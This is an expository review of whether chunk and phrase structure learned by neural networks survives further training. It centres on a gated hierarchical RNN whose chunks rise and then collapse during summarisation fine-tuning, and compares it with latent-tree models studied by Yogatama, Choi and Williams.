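# Whether phrase structure learned by neural language models persists as training continues

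## Chunks, phrases and what counts as keeping them

A neural language model is a network that learns from text to predict text. Linguists describe text as words grouped into phrases, and many studies have found traces of these groupings inside networks that were never taught grammar. Most of these studies look at networks that have finished training. Less research has examined whether a network that forms phrase-like units while learning a task still has them after it has learned more.

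Phrase structure learned by a neural language model may not persist as training continues. In *The Emergence of Chunking Structures with Hierarchical RNN*, Wu, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) trained a network whose phrase-like units improved for a few thousand steps and then disappeared, while its performance on the task kept rising. They call such structure transient. How general this is matters to anyone who hopes to understand a model by finding familiar units inside it, since units that vanish with more training are a poor guide to the finished model. But whether phrase structure persists depends on what a phrase is and on what it takes for a network to have one.

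### One sentence described in three ways

A chunk is a group of consecutive words that form a simple phrase, and no chunk contains another. Wu and colleagues give the example "The cat | ate | deeply fried fish", with bars between the chunks.

The idea goes back to Abney (1991), whose *Parsing By Chunks* starts from his intuition that he read sentences a chunk at a time. His typical chunk is one content word with function words such as "the" or "of" around it. Not every content word heads a chunk. "Proud" heads one in "a man proud of his son" but not in "the proud man", where it stands between "the" and the noun that "the" belongs to. Word order within a chunk hardly varies and a simple grammar can describe it, whereas the way chunks combine depends much more on the particular words that head them. Abney's parser therefore had two stages, a chunker that grouped words into chunks and an attacher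 that joined the chunks into a full tree. He also cited psychological work on where readers pause, though by his account the units that best fit the pauses were closely related to chunks rather than chunks themselves.

Tjong Kim Sang and Buchholz (2000), in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2000 Shared Task*, turned chunking into a standard test. They extracted chunks automatically from the Penn Treebank's parse trees of *Wall Street Journal* sentences. Roughly, each chunk ends at the head of its phrase. An adjective phrase in front of a noun joins the noun's chunk, so "deeply fried fish" is one chunk. The four nested verb phrases that begin in "may not want to sell" also form one chunk.

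Abney keeps a preposition together with its noun phrase, so "of the rocks" is one chunk, but the CoNLL labels would split it after "of". A network that had learned Abney's chunks would therefore score lower on the CoNLL labels, even though its chunks would be just as phrase-like.

Chunks don't overlap or nest, so one label per word is enough to record them. *Text Chunking using Transformation-Based Learning* (Ramshaw and Marcus, 1995) introduced the scheme that later work builds on, in which B marks the first word of a chunk and I marks each remaining word. The cat sentence is labelled B I B B I I. The CoNLL data also include the type of each chunk and a third label, O, for anything outside a chunk, mostly punctuation. Wu and colleagues use only B and I.

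Phrase structure, in contrast, is nested. The same sentence, with parentheses around each phrase, is ((The cat) (ate ((deeply fried) fish))). The phrase "ate deeply fried fish" contains "deeply fried fish", which contains "deeply fried". Flat chunks cannot represent this nesting, so a network could represent every chunk boundary correctly and still lack the tree.

A dependency analysis links words directly instead of grouping them into phrases. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes each link as running from a head, the central organising word, to a dependent that modifies or completes it. Every word except the root has exactly one head. In the example, the root is "ate". "Cat" depends on it as subject and "fish" as object; "the" depends on "cat", "fried" on "fish" and "deeply" on "fried". The two kinds of analysis are closely related, since *Universal Dependencies*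 (de Marneffe and colleagues, 2021) treats a phrase as a head together with the words that depend on it.

Measuring chunks is still different from measuring dependencies. Three of the five links in the cat sentence lie within a chunk, and two cross a boundary between chunks. If a component of a network links verbs to their objects, that is evidence of a dependency, but it does not show whether the network marks where "deeply fried fish" begins.

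### Scoring a set of chunks

The usual score is phrase F1, which counts a proposed chunk as correct only if both its ends match those of a reference chunk. Precision P is the share of proposed chunks that are correct, and recall R is the share of reference chunks that were proposed. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R).

Suppose a network makes every word of the cat sentence its own chunk. This gives six chunks, and only "ate" is correct. Precision is 1/6, recall is 1/3, and F1 is 2/9, or about 0.22. The table compares this with other ways of dividing the sentence.

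| Proposed chunks | Labels | Labels correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (The cat) (ate) (deeply fried fish) | B I B B I I | 6 of 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (The cat) (ate deeply) (fried fish) | B I B I B I | 4 of 6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| (The) (cat) (ate) (deeply) (fried) (fish) | B B B B B B | 3 of 6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0.22 |
| (The cat ate deeply fried fish) | B I I I I I | 4 of 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

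One misplaced boundary makes two chunks wrong. Tagging accuracy, the share of correct labels, can be higher even when chunking is worse. It is higher for the last row, which contains no correct chunk, than for the row above it. Tjong Kim Sang and Buchholz advise against using it as a measure because accuracy on labels is only loosely related to success on chunks.

On real text, cutting at every word scores well above 0.22, because many chunks are single words. If a text has n words and k chunks, s of them one word long, cutting everywhere gives F1 = 2s/(n + k). The CoNLL training data contain 106,978 chunks in 211,727 tokens (words and punctuation marks), or about one chunk for every two tokens. A fifth of the chunks are prepositional, and most of these are a lone preposition. If there is one chunk for every two words and three in five chunks are a single word long, the formula gives 0.40.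 A network can reach that score without grouping any words, so it is a more sensible floor than zero.

On the CoNLL test, a baseline that gave each part of speech its most common chunk label had an F1 score of 77.07%, compared with 93.48% for the best of the eleven systems entered. Much of chunking therefore follows from knowing the parts of speech, so a researcher who finds chunk information in a network may mostly have found part-of-speech information.

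### The parts of a network

A network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and each training step changes the weights slightly to reduce it. In end-to-end training, all the parts change together and the only signal is the error on the final task, so no part receives a separate correction about phrases. The network's intermediate structure is any organisation of the input that it forms before producing an output.

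The network computes in stages, called layers, and the values it produces for a particular sentence are its activations. A recurrent network reads the words in order and passes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each word to the next. A transformer, the design behind current large language models, keeps a separate list, also called a hidden state, for each token (a word or a piece of one) at every layer. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights that sum to one to the tokens it can draw on, then passes on a weighted average of their contents. Jurafsky and Martin note that the original transformer had eight parallel heads in a layer, and that models stack from 12 to 96 layers or more.

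Pretraining usually means a long first phase in which a model learns to predict words across a very large body of text, as Jurafsky and Martin use the term. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower task or dataset. Wu and colleagues instead use "pretraining" for a stage in which their network learns chunk labels produced by an automatic parser. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training. Without checkpoints, there is usually no earlier version to compare the finished model with.

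### Three senses of having a structure

The clearest case is a network with an explicit variable for chunks. Wu and colleagues built their network around a chunk gate, a number between 0 and 1 at each word, where values near 1 correspond to B and values near 0 to I. The gate controls how the network combines words, so one can read the network's chunks from the gate values and score them. Few networks have such a variable, and ordinary language models do not.

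To test whether a neural language model has phrase structure, researchers mostly train a probe, a small classifier, to decode a property such as "this word starts a chunk" from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain that information in some form. This is a fairly weak sense of having a structure, because the words of a sentence largely determine its chunks. A network that preserves the words also preserves the chunks for any probe powerful enough to compute them, so the significance of the result depends heavily on how simple the probe is.

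In the most demanding sense, a network keeps a structure only if its output depends on it. To show this, a researcher has to change the structure inside the network and see whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) gives an example from work by Ferrando and Costa-jussà on how Gemma 2B, a small language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. When they steered the relevant activations for Spanish sentences towards those for English ones, the grammatical number of the predicted verb flipped.

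Good performance does not establish any of these. A model that gives "Many girls insulted themselves" a higher probability than "Many girls insulted herself" has got the agreement right, but it may have done so by grouping "many girls" as the subject or by relying on a nearby plural noun.

The distinction between information that can be decoded from a model and information the model uses matters in practice because more studies test for the first than the second. Graichen and colleagues reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers. Of the 147 probing studies whose outcomes they coded, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, though they suspect publication bias raised this figure. By their count, only 19% of studies intervened on the model. They also noticed that probes did about equally well across grammatical phenomena while the models' actual performance varied a lot, which would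 be unexpected if decodability tracked use.

### Four things that further training can do

With more training, a network may keep a structure it had at an early checkpoint, in the same place and the same form, or lose it. The structure may also survive in two ways that look like loss to an observer who repeats only the measurements that worked before.

Re-encoding can make an old probe fail even though the hidden states still contain the same information. A hidden state h is a list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. A simple probe computes the dot product w·h for a fixed direction w and compares the result with a threshold. If training rotates all the hidden states, so that each h becomes Rh, the old probe computes w·Rh, which may be useless. A new probe with direction Rw recovers the original value exactly, because (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h for any rotation R.

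The other is a change in which head supplies the information. A head in one layer may supply some grammatical information at first, and a head in another layer may supply it later. Switching off the original head then does little harm, although the model still relies on the information.

An invented case shows how the senses and the outcomes can differ. A small summarising network has a chunk gate and, for each word, a hidden state of two numbers.

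| Word | Correct label | Gate, early | Gate, late | Hidden state, early | Hidden state, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | B | 0.9 | 0.9 | (1.0, 0.1) | (0.2, 1.1) |
| cat | I | 0.1 | 0.8 | (−0.9, 0.2) | (0.1, −0.8) |
| ate | B | 0.9 | 0.9 | (1.1, −0.1) | (−0.2, 0.9) |
| deeply | B | 0.8 | 0.9 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.1, 1.0) |
| fried | I | 0.2 | 0.8 | (−1.0, 0.1) | (0.2, −0.7) |
| fish | I | 0.1 | 0.9 | (−1.1, −0.2) | (−0.1, −1.2) |

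At the early checkpoint, the gate is above one half at exactly the right words, and F1 is 1. At the late checkpoint, it is above one half everywhere, so every word is treated as a chunk and F1 falls to 0.22. The late hidden states still separate the words perfectly, because their second number is positive at the start of a chunk and negative elsewhere. At the early checkpoint, the first number did this. A probe trained on the early states and applied unchanged to the late ones therefore labels only three of the six words correctly, which is chance level, while a new probe labels all six correctly. The chunk structure is lost from the gate but can still be decoded from the hidden state, where it is now encoded differently.

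To test whether the late network also uses the information, one could set the second number to zero for every word and run the network again. If the summary stays the same, the network probably wasn't using the information, or else another component carries a copy. If the summary changes, the network was using that number, though not necessarily for chunks, because the number may carry other information too.

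### Training time and depth

In this literature, "persistence" also commonly refers to how far grammatical information remains readable through the layers of a finished transformer, rather than over the course of training. Graichen and colleagues looked at 56 studies that report where probes do best, and the most common answer was the middle layers. Those studies usually describe the encoding as stronger there than elsewhere, but not confined to those layers. If a probe does worse in the upper layers, phrase information has become harder to read on its way to the output. This drop is measured on one set of weights, and it could occur even in a model whose middle layers had been getting steadily better at phrases throughout training.

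Suppose chunk boundaries are easiest to read at layer 6 early in training and at layer 9 later. A researcher who probes only layer 6 at every checkpoint will see probe accuracy rise and then fall, and won't be able to tell this shift between layers from a real loss.

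## A network with a chunk gate that learns phrases and then drops them

Wu and colleagues set out to build a network that could find chunks without hand-labelled examples, and they found by accident that its chunks disappeared as training continued. They started with a network that Deshmukh, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had trained on chunk labels derived from an automatic parser, in *Unsupervised Chunking as Syntactic Structure Induction with a Knowledge-Transfer Approach*. They reasoned that a network needs sensible phrases to summarise well, so training it further on tasks such as summarisation would improve its chunks. The chunks improved only for the first few thousand steps.

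### Two recurrent networks joined by a gate

A pretrained transformer encoder reads the whole sentence and turns the word at each position t into a vector x(t) that reflects both the word and its context. Two recurrent networks then run over these vectors. The lower one reads words and keeps a state w(t) for the chunk in progress. The upper one reads completed chunks and keeps a state c(t) for the sentence so far.

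At each word the network computes a score s(t) and converts it into the chunk gate m(t):

s(t) = A · [w(t−1); c(t−1); x(t)]

m(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(t)))

A is a set of learned weights, and the semicolons mean that the three vectors are joined end to end. A score of zero gives a gate of 0.5, a large positive score gives a gate near 1, and a large negative score gives a gate near 0. The boundaries the network has already placed have shaped w(t−1) and c(t−1), so they influence its next decision, whereas an ordinary tagger labels each word without regard to the boundaries it has already placed.

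A gate of 1 is a "cut", meaning that a new chunk starts at this word. The lower network then restarts from a learned initial state, and the upper network takes in the chunk that has just ended. A gate of 0 means "no cut", in which case the lower network carries on and the upper network stays as it was. With f and g as the update functions of the lower and upper networks, the two cases are:

| | Lower state (current chunk) | Upper state (sentence so far) |
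|---|---|---|
| Cut | f(x(t), initial state) | g(w(t−1), c(t−1)) |
| No cut | f(x(t), w(t−1)) | c(t−1) |

In practice the gate is rarely exactly 0 or 1, so the network computes both cases and mixes them:

w(t) = m(t) · w_cut(t) + (1 − m(t)) · w_nocut(t)

c(t) = m(t) · c_cut(t) + (1 − m(t)) · c_nocut(t)

The stated reason for this soft mixture is that chunk boundaries can be ambiguous. When Deshmukh and colleagues compared the soft mixture with a hard choice, it raised phrase F1 only from 67.90 to 68.12. It matters more for the later training, because a smoothly varying gate can be adjusted using the error on a summary.

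If the gate is exactly 1 at the start of each chunk in "The cat | ate | deeply fried fish" and 0 elsewhere, the lower network starts at "The" and adds "cat". At "ate", the gate is 1, so the upper network takes in the state for "The cat" and the lower network restarts with "ate" alone. At "deeply", the upper network takes in the state for "ate", and the lower network restarts with "deeply" and then adds "fried" and "fish". By these equations, the last chunk reaches the upper network only if the gate is 1 again after it, for example at an end-of-sentence marker.

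### How the gate affects the output

A second transformer component, the decoder, writes the summary or translation one token at a time. Its attention runs over the upper states c(t), so whatever it learns about the input has passed through the chunking. For each position, the attention weight is proportional to

exp(q·k / √d + γ · s(t))

where q is a query vector from the decoder, k is a key vector from the upper state at that position, d is their length and γ is a constant. The first term is ordinary attention. The second gives more attention to positions where the gate is high, since those are where the upper state has just taken in a chunk.

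Wu and colleagues set γ to 0.1, which makes this second term fairly weak. Because s = ln(m/(1 − m)), the term multiplies the attention weight by (m/(1 − m))^0.1. A word with a gate of 0.9 therefore gets about 1.55 times the attention of a word with a gate of 0.1, all else being equal. The gate probably has most of its influence through its other role, which is to decide when the upper state changes.

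When Wu and colleagues trained this arrangement on the task alone, the scores drifted towards zero and the gates towards 0.5. Every state was then an even blend of restarting and continuing, and one could no longer read chunks from the gate. They added an auxiliary loss to prevent this. For each sentence, it ranks the words by gate value, pushes the top κ% towards 1 and pushes the rest towards 0:

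(m(t) − 1)² for the top κ%, and m(t)² for the others

They add up these penalties over the sentence and add 0.1 times the sum to the task loss. Using validation data, they set κ to 50% for summarisation and translation and 60% for entailment generation. If the six gates in the cat sentence were 0.55, 0.48, 0.56, 0.53, 0.49 and 0.47, a κ of 50% would push "The", "ate" and "deeply" towards 1 and the other words towards 0. The auxiliary loss sets a target for the number of chunks and sharpens the network's existing ranking, but it contains no information about which words start chunks.

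### Chunk labels from an unsupervised parser

A network that starts from random weights is unlikely to settle on chunks that a linguist would recognise, so its training begins with chunk labels. Deshmukh and colleagues obtained these from Compound PCFG, a parser by Kim, Dyer and Rush that learns a grammar from raw text. The grammar's rules split each phrase into two parts, and the parser's training adjusts the grammar to make the observed sentences as probable as possible. For a new sentence, the parser returns its best binary tree, with no names on the phrases.

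They converted trees into chunks with what they call the maximal left-branching rule. A group of words is left-branching if it builds up from the left one word at a time, as in (((a b) c) d). The rule makes a chunk of every left-branching group that isn't part of a larger left-branching group. In the tree ((The cat) (ate ((deeply fried) fish))), "deeply fried fish" is a chunk because it is left-branching, but the larger group that adds "ate" is not, since it has a three-word group on its right. The other two chunks are "The cat" and "ate".

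The rule assigns each word to exactly one chunk. A single word counts as a left-branching group, so every word belongs to at least one maximal group. No word can belong to two, because two groups in the same tree are either separate or nested, and if they are nested the smaller one isn't maximal.

The rule relies on English sentences branching mostly to the right, so a left-branching group tends to mark closely related words. It can go wrong even on a sensible tree. For example, if the parser groups "the proud man" as (the (proud man)), the rule makes "the" a chunk by itself. On the CoNLL-2000 test, the left-branching rule scored 62.89, the right-branching version scored 40.83, and a rule that allowed only chunks of one or two words scored 55.72.

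In this first stage of training, the network learns to match its gates to the parser's labels, using the unlabelled sentences of the CoNLL training set. It ends up more accurate than those labels. In two of Wu and colleagues' examples, the parser treated "grants relief" and "In January he" as chunks, and the trained network split both. Wu and colleagues suggest that learning from many sentences averages out the parser's mistakes. To test this, they trained the network on correct labels, and it scored 96.67. When they flipped 40% of the labels at random, the score fell only to 91.52.

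Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on one of three tasks. In summarisation, the network writes headlines for news text from Gigaword, a collection of 3.8 million news items. In entailment generation, it reads a sentence and writes another that follows from it. The third task is English-to-German translation. They had also tried classification tasks, which barely improved the chunks, perhaps because one label per example gives the gate too little to learn from.

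### Scores at the best checkpoint

The scores below are phrase F1 percentages. BART is a pretrained encoder-decoder transformer, and mBART is its multilingual version.

| Method | CoNLL-2000 | Gigaword |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model trained on correct labels | 87.68 | 87.54 |
| Llama2-7B, prompted to mark the chunks | 48.12 | 34.38 |
| Compound PCFG with the left-branching rule | 62.89 | 25.69 |
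| Gated network with BART, after the parser's labels | 68.57 | 64.60 |
| The same, then summarisation | 70.83 | 70.66 |
| The same, then entailment generation | 69.68 | 67.15 |
| Gated network with mBART, after the parser's labels | 68.65 | 67.08 |
| The same, then translation | 69.77 | 67.91 |

Cutting at every word would give an F1 of 0.407, or 40.7 on this table's scale, which refines the earlier rough estimate of 0.40. Based on the counts in *Open Information Extraction via Chunks* (2023), the CoNLL test set has 23,852 chunks, excluding tokens that belong to no chunk, and 13,234 of these chunks are one word long. The test set has 47,377 tokens according to *Statistical and Computational Tradeoffs in Stochastic Composite Likelihood* (2010), and 41,197 of them are inside chunks. The F1 is therefore 2 × 13,234 / (41,197 + 23,852).

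A method that cuts between words that rarely occur together scored 35.64 on CoNLL, and an unsupervised hidden Markov model scored 25.04. Both fell below that floor, so they would have done better by cutting everywhere. Llama2-7B beat the floor by about seven points. It is an old and small model by now, and its score reflects a single prompt, so the result is weak evidence of how well a current model could mark chunks on request.

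Fine-tuning on summarisation helped most, raising F1 by 6.1 points on Gigaword and 2.3 on CoNLL. It also raised F1 on text from the other two tasks. On English sentences from the translation data, the network fine-tuned on summarisation reached 75.87, compared with 71.85 for the one fine-tuned on translation. Wu and colleagues suggest that summarising is naturally connected to chunking, since some older summarisers extracted key phrases. The other two tasks produced gains of around one or two points. Translation raised F1 on its own data only from 71.24 to 71.85, which could be noise, since the tables give one score per network and don't show how much scores vary over repeated runs.

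### The rise and the fall

All the fine-tuned scores in the table come from early in fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues plotted phrase F1 as fine-tuning went on, alongside ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the network's output shares with a reference text. Phrase F1 peaked within a few thousand steps and then fell, while ROUGE-1 rose throughout.

The peak comes after only about 4% of the Gigaword training set, since each step uses 32 examples and 5,000 steps cover 160,000 news items. Wu and colleagues say that fine-tuning needs less than one pass through the data, and that this would seem unreasonable if the aim weren't to catch the chunks before they disappear.

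Wu and colleagues ran the summarisation experiment in four versions, with and without the parser's labels and with and without the auxiliary loss. Only the version with both ever improved its chunks. All four ended at an F1 of about 40, and when the researchers checked the predictions by hand, they found a cut at almost every word. That score is close to the floor of 40.7, though their curves are for Gigaword and the floor is for CoNLL.

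An F1 of 40 may not mean the same thing in all four versions. Without the auxiliary loss, the gates tend towards 0.5. If they settle just above it, every word counts as a cut even though no gate is close to 1. With the auxiliary loss, cuts at nearly every word more likely reflect high gate values. The average gate value would distinguish these cases, but the F1 scores can't.

### Were the chunks a convenient step?

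Wu and colleagues hypothesize that chunks are a meaningful abstraction of language, and that a network that hasn't yet mastered its task produces something like them as a "convenient intermediate step". They suggest that with more training, the network replaces the chunks with features that work better but are hard to interpret.

I would expect two things if it were true. Neither was observed.

Wu and colleagues compared the network trained on the parser's labels with one whose gate and recurrent networks started from random weights. The network that already had chunks learned to summarise slightly more slowly, although it should have learned faster if chunks make summarising easier to learn. *Unsupervised Chunking with Hierarchical RNN* (Wu, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2023), the preprint that first reported the rise and fall and proposed the explanation, does not include this comparison.

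A network without chunks should also develop some early in training, when they would be most convenient, but the versions that skipped the parser's labels never improved at chunking. Summarisation only refined chunks that the network already had, raising F1 from 64.60 to 70.66. The case is therefore weaker evidence about structure that arises spontaneously than the word "emergence" in the article's title suggests.

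Wu and colleagues say learning is slower because the parser's labels constrain the network, whereas a random start leaves it more flexible. They also cite earlier work by Li, Mou and Keller, who argue that many different internal structures can support the same task and that the starting point determines which one a network finds. This is consistent with the slow start but harder to reconcile with the later fall, because a network that started near the chunks should have stayed there if they were one of several stable solutions.

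The early rise in F1 could also come from fine-tuning steadily increasing the number of cuts. If the network begins with slightly too few, it will pass through roughly the right number on the way to cutting everywhere, so F1 may rise and then fall even if chunks never help with the task. One of the published examples fits this explanation. Fine-tuning split "In January", which was one chunk after the first stage, into "In" and "January", matching the CoNLL labels. But fine-tuning also joined "certain estate-tax returns" into one chunk, which required removing cuts. Extra cutting therefore can't explain all of the improvement, though it could explain some of it. Plotting precision, recall and the number of cuts over training would help separate the effect of extra cutting from other causes of the improvement.

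### What the decoder gains from a cut at every word

The equations suggest an explanation for the fall that doesn't depend on chunks having been useful earlier. This explanation is an inference from the design, and Wu and colleagues did not test it.

The upper state changes only at a cut, and the decoder receives only upper states. The table shows which words the upper state has taken in at each position of the cat sentence, first with correct chunks and then with every gate at 1.

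| Position | Cuts at chunk starts | Cuts at every word |
|---|---|---|
| The | nothing | nothing |
| cat | nothing | The |
| ate | The cat | The, cat |
| deeply | The cat, ate | The, cat, ate |
| fried | The cat, ate | The, cat, ate, deeply |
| fish | The cat, ate | The, cat, ate, deeply, fried |

The six positions hold only three different states when the chunks are correct, but six when there are cuts everywhere, which gives the decoder more states to choose from. A headline might need "fish" but not "deeply", and the decoder can pick out one word more easily if the words arrive separately than if the lower network has already compressed them into one vector.

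Cutting everywhere also simplifies the network. The lower state becomes f(x(t), initial state), which depends only on the current encoder vector. The upper network becomes an ordinary recurrent network that reads the words one at a time. If all the gate scores are equal, the extra attention term multiplies every weight by the same factor and cancels when the weights are normalised. The result is close to a standard encoder and decoder with a recurrent layer in between. The network loses little without the grouping, because each encoder vector already contains information about the surrounding words.

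Without the auxiliary loss, the gates' drift towards 0.5 has a similar effect on attention, since scores of zero also make the extra term cancel. The auxiliary loss is meant to prevent this drift, and it penalises cutting everywhere even more. With κ at 50%, the average penalty per word is 0.25 when all gates are at 0.5 and 0.5 when they are all at 1. The network still ended up cutting almost everywhere, which suggests that the task loss pushed it to do so.

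Once the gates are high, the auxiliary loss can do little to lower them. Its gradient with respect to the score is multiplied by the slope of the gate function, m(1 − m), which is 0.25 when the gate value m is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when m is 0.99. So the final state may partly reflect gates that got stuck, and it may not be the best arrangement for summarising.

Two experiments would test this account. The first is to freeze the gates at their values from the chunking peak, continue training everything else, and see whether ROUGE-1 ends up lower. The second is to force the late network's gates to the correct chunks and measure how much worse the summaries get, although they might get worse just because the network has adapted to constant cutting.

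### Keeping the chunks by rewarding them

The fall is easy to prevent. The 2025 article adds another experiment, in which Wu and colleagues kept the loss on the parser's labels during summarisation training instead of dropping it after the first stage. Chunking performance reached a similar peak and then mostly stayed there.

So the chunks decline when nothing in the loss rewards them, but a continuing reward is enough to preserve them through further training. The peak was as high as before even though the parser's labels are poor, with an F1 of 62.89 on CoNLL. The network evidently kept its improvements over the labels even while it was being trained to match them.

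If the bottleneck account is right, a network that has to keep its chunks should end up summarising somewhat worse. It is unclear whether the blended run did, because Wu and colleagues discuss only its chunking scores. They did not adopt blending as their main method because they thought the parser's labels were imperfect and wanted the network to be free to depart from them.

### Limits of the evidence

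The 2025 results are all for English text. The left-branching rule would need to change for a language such as Japanese, which branches the other way. Deshmukh and colleagues tried the first stage on German, where the gain over the parser was small, from 55.94 to 57.14. Nobody has published results showing the rise and fall in a second language with this network.

Wu and colleagues never train on correct chunk labels, but they use them to choose which checkpoint to keep. Few labelled sentences are needed. Ten gave an F1 of 69.97 on Gigaword, and a hundred gave 70.66. Someone who trained the same network only to write good summaries would have no reason to stop at the chunking peak, and would keep the later checkpoint, which has a better ROUGE-1 score but puts a chunk boundary at almost every word.

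Gigaword and the other two task datasets have no human chunk labels, so their reference chunks come from the chunker in NLTK, a standard language-processing toolkit. That chunker scores 83.71 on CoNLL, so the score of 70.66 on Gigaword measures agreement with a chunker that makes a fair number of mistakes. The fall to 40 is far too large to be caused by labelling errors, but they make the size of the early gain less certain. The CoNLL gain of 2.3 points is more reliable because it is measured against chunks from the treebank.

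The timing of the peak might also depend on the learning rate schedule. The learning rate rises over the first tenth of the planned steps and then declines. One pass through Gigaword takes about 119,000 steps, so in a run planned for that length, the chunking peak would come while the learning rate was still rising. A run with a constant learning rate would show whether the peak moves.

The most important gap is that Wu and colleagues did not train a probe on the encoder's vectors at the peak and again after the fall. Phrase F1 here measures only the gate. Some evidence suggests the vectors held chunk information to begin with. A simple tagger on top of BERT, another pretrained encoder, scored 66.67 on CoNLL after training on the parser's labels, against 68.12 for the full gated network on the same encoder. If most of the chunking can be done without the two recurrent networks, the gate could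 stop marking chunks while the encoder still represented them. But the learning curves are equally compatible with a network that has lost chunk information altogether.

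## Other networks that learn their own segmentation

The collapse of the chunk gate could be specific to one design. Several other networks also learn to group their input while learning a task, and they help show whether a task loss alone can preserve a linguistic grouping. Latent-tree models, which drew attention around 2017, build a complete binary tree over each sentence without training on correct trees. Some more recent language models read text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters, and learn where to divide them into chunks.

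### Trees learned from a sentence task

In *Learning to Compose Words into Sentences with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Yogatama, Blunsom and colleagues trained a network to choose the order in which it combines words. Its "shift" operation puts the next word on a stack, and its "reduce" operation replaces the top two items with one vector that combines them. Each valid sequence of operations builds a different tree. For "The cat ate", the sequence shift, shift, reduce, shift, reduce gives ((The cat) ate), while three shifts followed by two reduces give (The (cat ate)).

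At each step, a small policy network assigns probabilities to the two operations, and the model samples one. The vector left at the end represents the whole sentence, and a classifier uses it for a task such as judging whether a film review is positive. Since a discrete choice has no gradient, Yogatama and colleagues trained the policy with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes sampled operations more likely when they lead to a high reward. The reward depends on the probability the classifier gave to the correct answer. A six-word sentence takes eleven operations, and the policy gets one reward, after the last.

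The learned trees gave an accuracy of 86.5% on film reviews, compared with 85.3% for conventional parse trees and 84.7% for reading the words left to right. The learned groups included some noun phrases and simple verb phrases, but the trees branched to the left overall, whereas English phrases mostly branch to the right.

Yogatama and colleagues trained one version of their model similarly to the chunk gate. For the first few passes through the data, they also rewarded it for matching a parser's trees, and then they dropped that reward. This version had the lowest error of their models at rating how related two sentences are (0.320, against 0.359 for trees learned from the task alone). Early guidance from a parser can therefore help with a task, although it slightly slowed the chunk-gate network. These scores don't measure whether the trees stayed close to the parser's after the extra reward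 stopped.

Choi and colleagues built another latent-tree model, the Gumbel Tree-LSTM, which builds trees from the bottom up. At each step, it computes a candidate vector for every pair of neighbouring items, scores the candidates, and merges one pair. It adds random noise to the scores so that it tries different trees. The forward pass selects a single pair, and the backward pass uses the gradient of a smooth approximation to that selection. This avoids REINFORCE, but the gradient is approximate.

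Both models did well at their tasks, so they might have found a better grammar than the linguists'. Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017) tested this in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?* by rebuilding both models and training them to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The table gives accuracy on MultiNLI, a varied collection of such sentence pairs. "Agreement" is the F1 between trees from separate training runs, and the last column is the F1 against the Penn Treebank. This F1 covers all the nested phrases in a tree, so it isn't comparable with phrase F1 for chunks.

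| Source of the trees | Accuracy | Agreement | Treebank F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to parse | 68.1 | 73.2 | 54.3 |
| Gumbel model | 69.5 | 49.9 | 19.0 |
| Reinforcement-learning model | 67.3 | 92.7 | 13.2 |
| Parser's trees, supplied as input | 68.2 | – | – |
| Random trees | 68.0 | 32.6 | 21.3 |
| Balanced trees | 68.2 | 100 | 21.3 |
| No tree (ordinary recurrent network) | 69.1 | – | – |

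Neither latent-tree model matched the treebank better than random trees did. The Gumbel model had the highest accuracy, but two runs of it agreed on only about half of their phrases. If its advantage came from a particular grammar, separate runs should have found roughly the same one.

The reinforcement-learning model was consistent because it almost always merged words from left to right, with an F1 of 95.0 against purely left-branching trees. This made it roughly equivalent to an ordinary recurrent network. The chunk-gate network also approached an ordinary recurrent network when it cut at every word, so both models hardly used their mechanisms for grouping words.

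Yogatama and colleagues had reported more varied trees, with an F1 of 41.7 against a parser's trees on a related dataset. Williams and colleagues could tune their version to produce similar trees, but they got the trivial ones when they chose the settings purely for task accuracy. Selecting for the task thus removed whatever linguistic structure the trees had, much as choosing the checkpoint with the best summaries would have removed it from the chunk gate.

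### Why the task leaves the grouping open

A network that combined words in a random order scored 68.0%, and one that used a parser's trees scored 68.2%. Each figure is the best of five runs, and accuracy varied between runs by about a point, so the difference is too small to be meaningful. The part of the network that combines vectors had evidently learned to work with whatever order it was given.

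It performed less well when the word vectors carried no context. In the runs above, a small recurrent network first processed the sentence in both directions, so each word's vector reflected its neighbours. When Williams and colleagues removed this network, accuracy fell to 67.6% with the parser's trees and 66.2% with random ones. The grouping appears to matter more when no other component has already combined the words. In the chunk-gate network, the pretrained encoder had already combined them.

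If many trees serve the task equally well, the policy receives little guidance about which to choose. Suppose it gives tree a the probability π(a), and that tree earns the reward R(a). The average update that REINFORCE makes is proportional to

E[R(a) · ∇ log π(a)]

where E is the average over sampled trees and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's weights. If every tree earned the same reward r, this would equal r times the sum of ∇π(a) over all trees. That sum is zero, because the probabilities always add up to one. Any single sampled tree would still change the weights, so the policy would wander with nothing pulling it towards phrases or away from them.

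In practice, the rewards aren't exactly equal, but their differences are small compared with the noise. A six-word sentence has 42 possible binary trees, and a twenty-word sentence has about 1.8 billion. Each reward also depends on how good the classifier is at that moment. Williams and colleagues subtracted a running average of past rewards, which is a standard way to reduce the noise but can't create a preference between trees that earn the same reward.

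The reinforcement-learning model kept arriving at left-branching trees, which noise alone doesn't explain, because noise would lead different runs to different trees. Williams and colleagues point out that the left-branching solution is very easy to learn. The policy only has to reduce whenever it can, which takes one large bias term and no information about the words. A phrase-like policy has to depend on which words belong together, and this brings almost no gain.

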